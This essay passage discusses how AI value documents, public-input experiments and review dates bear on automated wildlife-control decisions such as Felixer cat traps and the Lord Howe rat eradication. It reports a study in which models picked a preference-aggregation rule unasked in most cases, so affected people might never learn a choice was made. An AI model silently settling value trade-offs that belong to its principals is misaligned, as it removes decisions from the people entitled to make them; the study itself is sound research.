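Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. Where reasonable people disagree because their values differ, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer an opinion, much as a judge or civil servant would. It also asks Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry rather than commit to one theory. The interests of non-human beings appear in a long list of things to weigh before acting, but the list is in no particular order and has no numerical weights.

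OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, took a similar approach in its 2025 versions. On questions with several serious answers, a model should describe the main views fairly and not steer the user towards one. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which a model should plainly call wrong. Regan or Wallach would include killing a healthy animal among these exceptions, while most people would consider it an open question. Staying neutral about killing cats therefore means taking a side on how serious it is.

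Neutrality is a policy for what a model says, and it gives little help to a model that has to decide whether to kill an animal. For that decision, the order of authority is the more important part of both documents. The company's own rules come first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. A conservation agency that deployed a model would be second in this order and could set the objective within the company's limits. A cat advocate in the nearest town couldn't give the model instructions, though it should take her interests into account.

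Both companies have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which about 1,000 Americans used Pol.is to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, casting more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less social bias than the second and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

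The method kept statements that had support across different groups of voters. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the questions that divide people. If half the participants had wanted an AI to protect every animal and half had wanted it to put species first, the method would have kept neither rule.

The changes that followed were modest. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to its rules for Claude 3 in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some passages. The public had influence but no authority, since each company decided what to accept. This is perhaps defensible for a chatbot, because people who dislike its values can use another, but neither a cat nor its owner can choose which traps the cat encounters.

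### Will the model choose the voting rule?

Even if the agency gives its model everyone's preferences, the model still needs a rule for combining them. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested whether three models would choose a rule without asking.

Each task gave a model two people's ratings of five options. In one case, the first person rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, and the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. C has the highest total, 10 against D's 8, but D has the higher minimum rating, 4 against C's 1. Du used 1,200 sets of ratings in which the option with the highest total was not the one with the highest minimum. Half of the sets were artificial, and half came from real people's ratings of films.

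When the request didn't say who should choose the rule for trading off two people's preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended one option in 93 to 98 percent of cases. When the user told them not to choose the rule, they almost never did. Instead, they showed which option each rule led to and asked the user to choose. When the user told them to pick a reasonable rule, they always picked one.

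The models didn't all pick the same rule. When allowed to choose, GPT and Qwen went with the highest total about 80 percent of the time on the artificial ratings, and Claude did so 53 percent of the time. On the film ratings, the figures were 58 percent for GPT, 86 for Qwen and 41 for Claude. Repeating a request changed the answer in 8 to 20 percent of cases. The models got all 1,500 test cases right when told which rule to use, so the variation wasn't due to an inability to follow one.

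These problems were small and simple, with two people, numerical ratings and no chance to negotiate. Real disputes would give a model more reasons to hesitate and more ways to go wrong. The practical result is still encouraging, because one sentence in the instructions was enough to make the model hand the choice back.

The choice of rule would matter at the reserve. In the earlier example, a volunteer scored "kill", "capture" and "record only" at 100, 60 and 0, and an advocate scored them at 0, 40 and 100. Each setting totals 100, so a model that maximized the total could choose any of them, while one that protected the less satisfied person would choose "capture". If the agency didn't specify a rule, the model would very likely pick one, and the volunteer and the advocate might never learn that there had been a choice.

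### How long should a decision last?

The New South Wales order on Felixers stays in force until somebody revokes it. That could leave its moral judgement unreviewed for too long, given how quickly conservationists' values have changed. Lynch and colleagues trace these changes over 70 years. Conservationists first wanted to preserve wilderness, an idea that people also misused to exclude Indigenous peoples. The focus then moved to biodiversity, in the 1990s to the services that nature provides to the economy, and after 2000 to human wellbeing and culture. Wildlife managers have discussed animal welfare since at least the 1970s, but it has only recently become a central value.

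The new values mostly added to the old ones instead of replacing them. An engineer who wants an objective to last should therefore expect to add terms to it as well as adjust its weights. For example, a machine built in 1960 to protect wilderness would have needed a new term to account for the people who lived there. This history suggests that an objective fixed for decades will probably become outdated, though it doesn't show that today's values are better than those of 1960 or that future values will be better still.

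van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, think that no robot will ever match people's values completely, partly because those values change and partly because nobody can consult everyone. They would accept a mismatch if the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and if people can still revise their assessment of the risk. A Felixer can meet the last condition if somebody actually goes back and looks. A review can't help the cats already dead, so the first review should come early.

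Regulators sometimes revisit their decisions. Brodifacoum, the poison used on Lord Howe, belongs to a class of rodent poisons that the APVMA has since decided to take off general sale, after a reconsideration lasting several years. The Australian Veterinary Association's *APVMA to ban public sale of rodenticides* cites the harm to wildlife and pets that eat poisoned rodents. The regulator had changed its mind about the poisons' side effects, not about killing rats, and trained users can still buy the products. A reconsideration on moral grounds would be harder to start, because no agency is responsible for noticing when moral views change.

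A review date would give somebody that job. The agency could, for example, approve the use of poison for three years, after which the machine would stop firing unless the agency renewed the approval and published its reasons. People who wanted the killing to continue would then have to make their case again, whereas under an open-ended order the burden falls on those who want it to stop. The agency also has to choose what the machine does if the deadline passes without a decision. In the invented reserve, the cage traps would be the better default, because using them for a year adds much less to the mammal's risk than only recording would.

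Appeals deal with particular mistakes. Before the ranger loads the poison, a neighbour should be able to challenge the placing of a device near her house, and an animal group should be able to challenge a threshold. To do that, the group would need to know the threshold, which the notice in New South Wales doesn't have to include. Both would also need legal standing, which the Inuit organisations lacked in Europe. Too many appeals could stop a programme, so each would need a deadline.

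Review dates suit traps better than eradications. Stopping halfway through poisoning an island is no use because the surviving rats will breed, and once the rats are gone, nobody on Lord Howe is likely to propose bringing them back. An eradication should therefore be reviewed before the poisoning starts. Lord Howe had two opportunities to do this, in 2015 and 2017, though the money granted in 2012 made both decisions look less open than they were.

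The Lord Howe Island Board now warns that keeping rodents out is harder than removing them, and that communities should know from the outset that the extra inspections and surveillance will be permanent. When about 110 people voted in 2015 to take the next step towards eradication, they were also deciding for everyone who would live on the island in the future.
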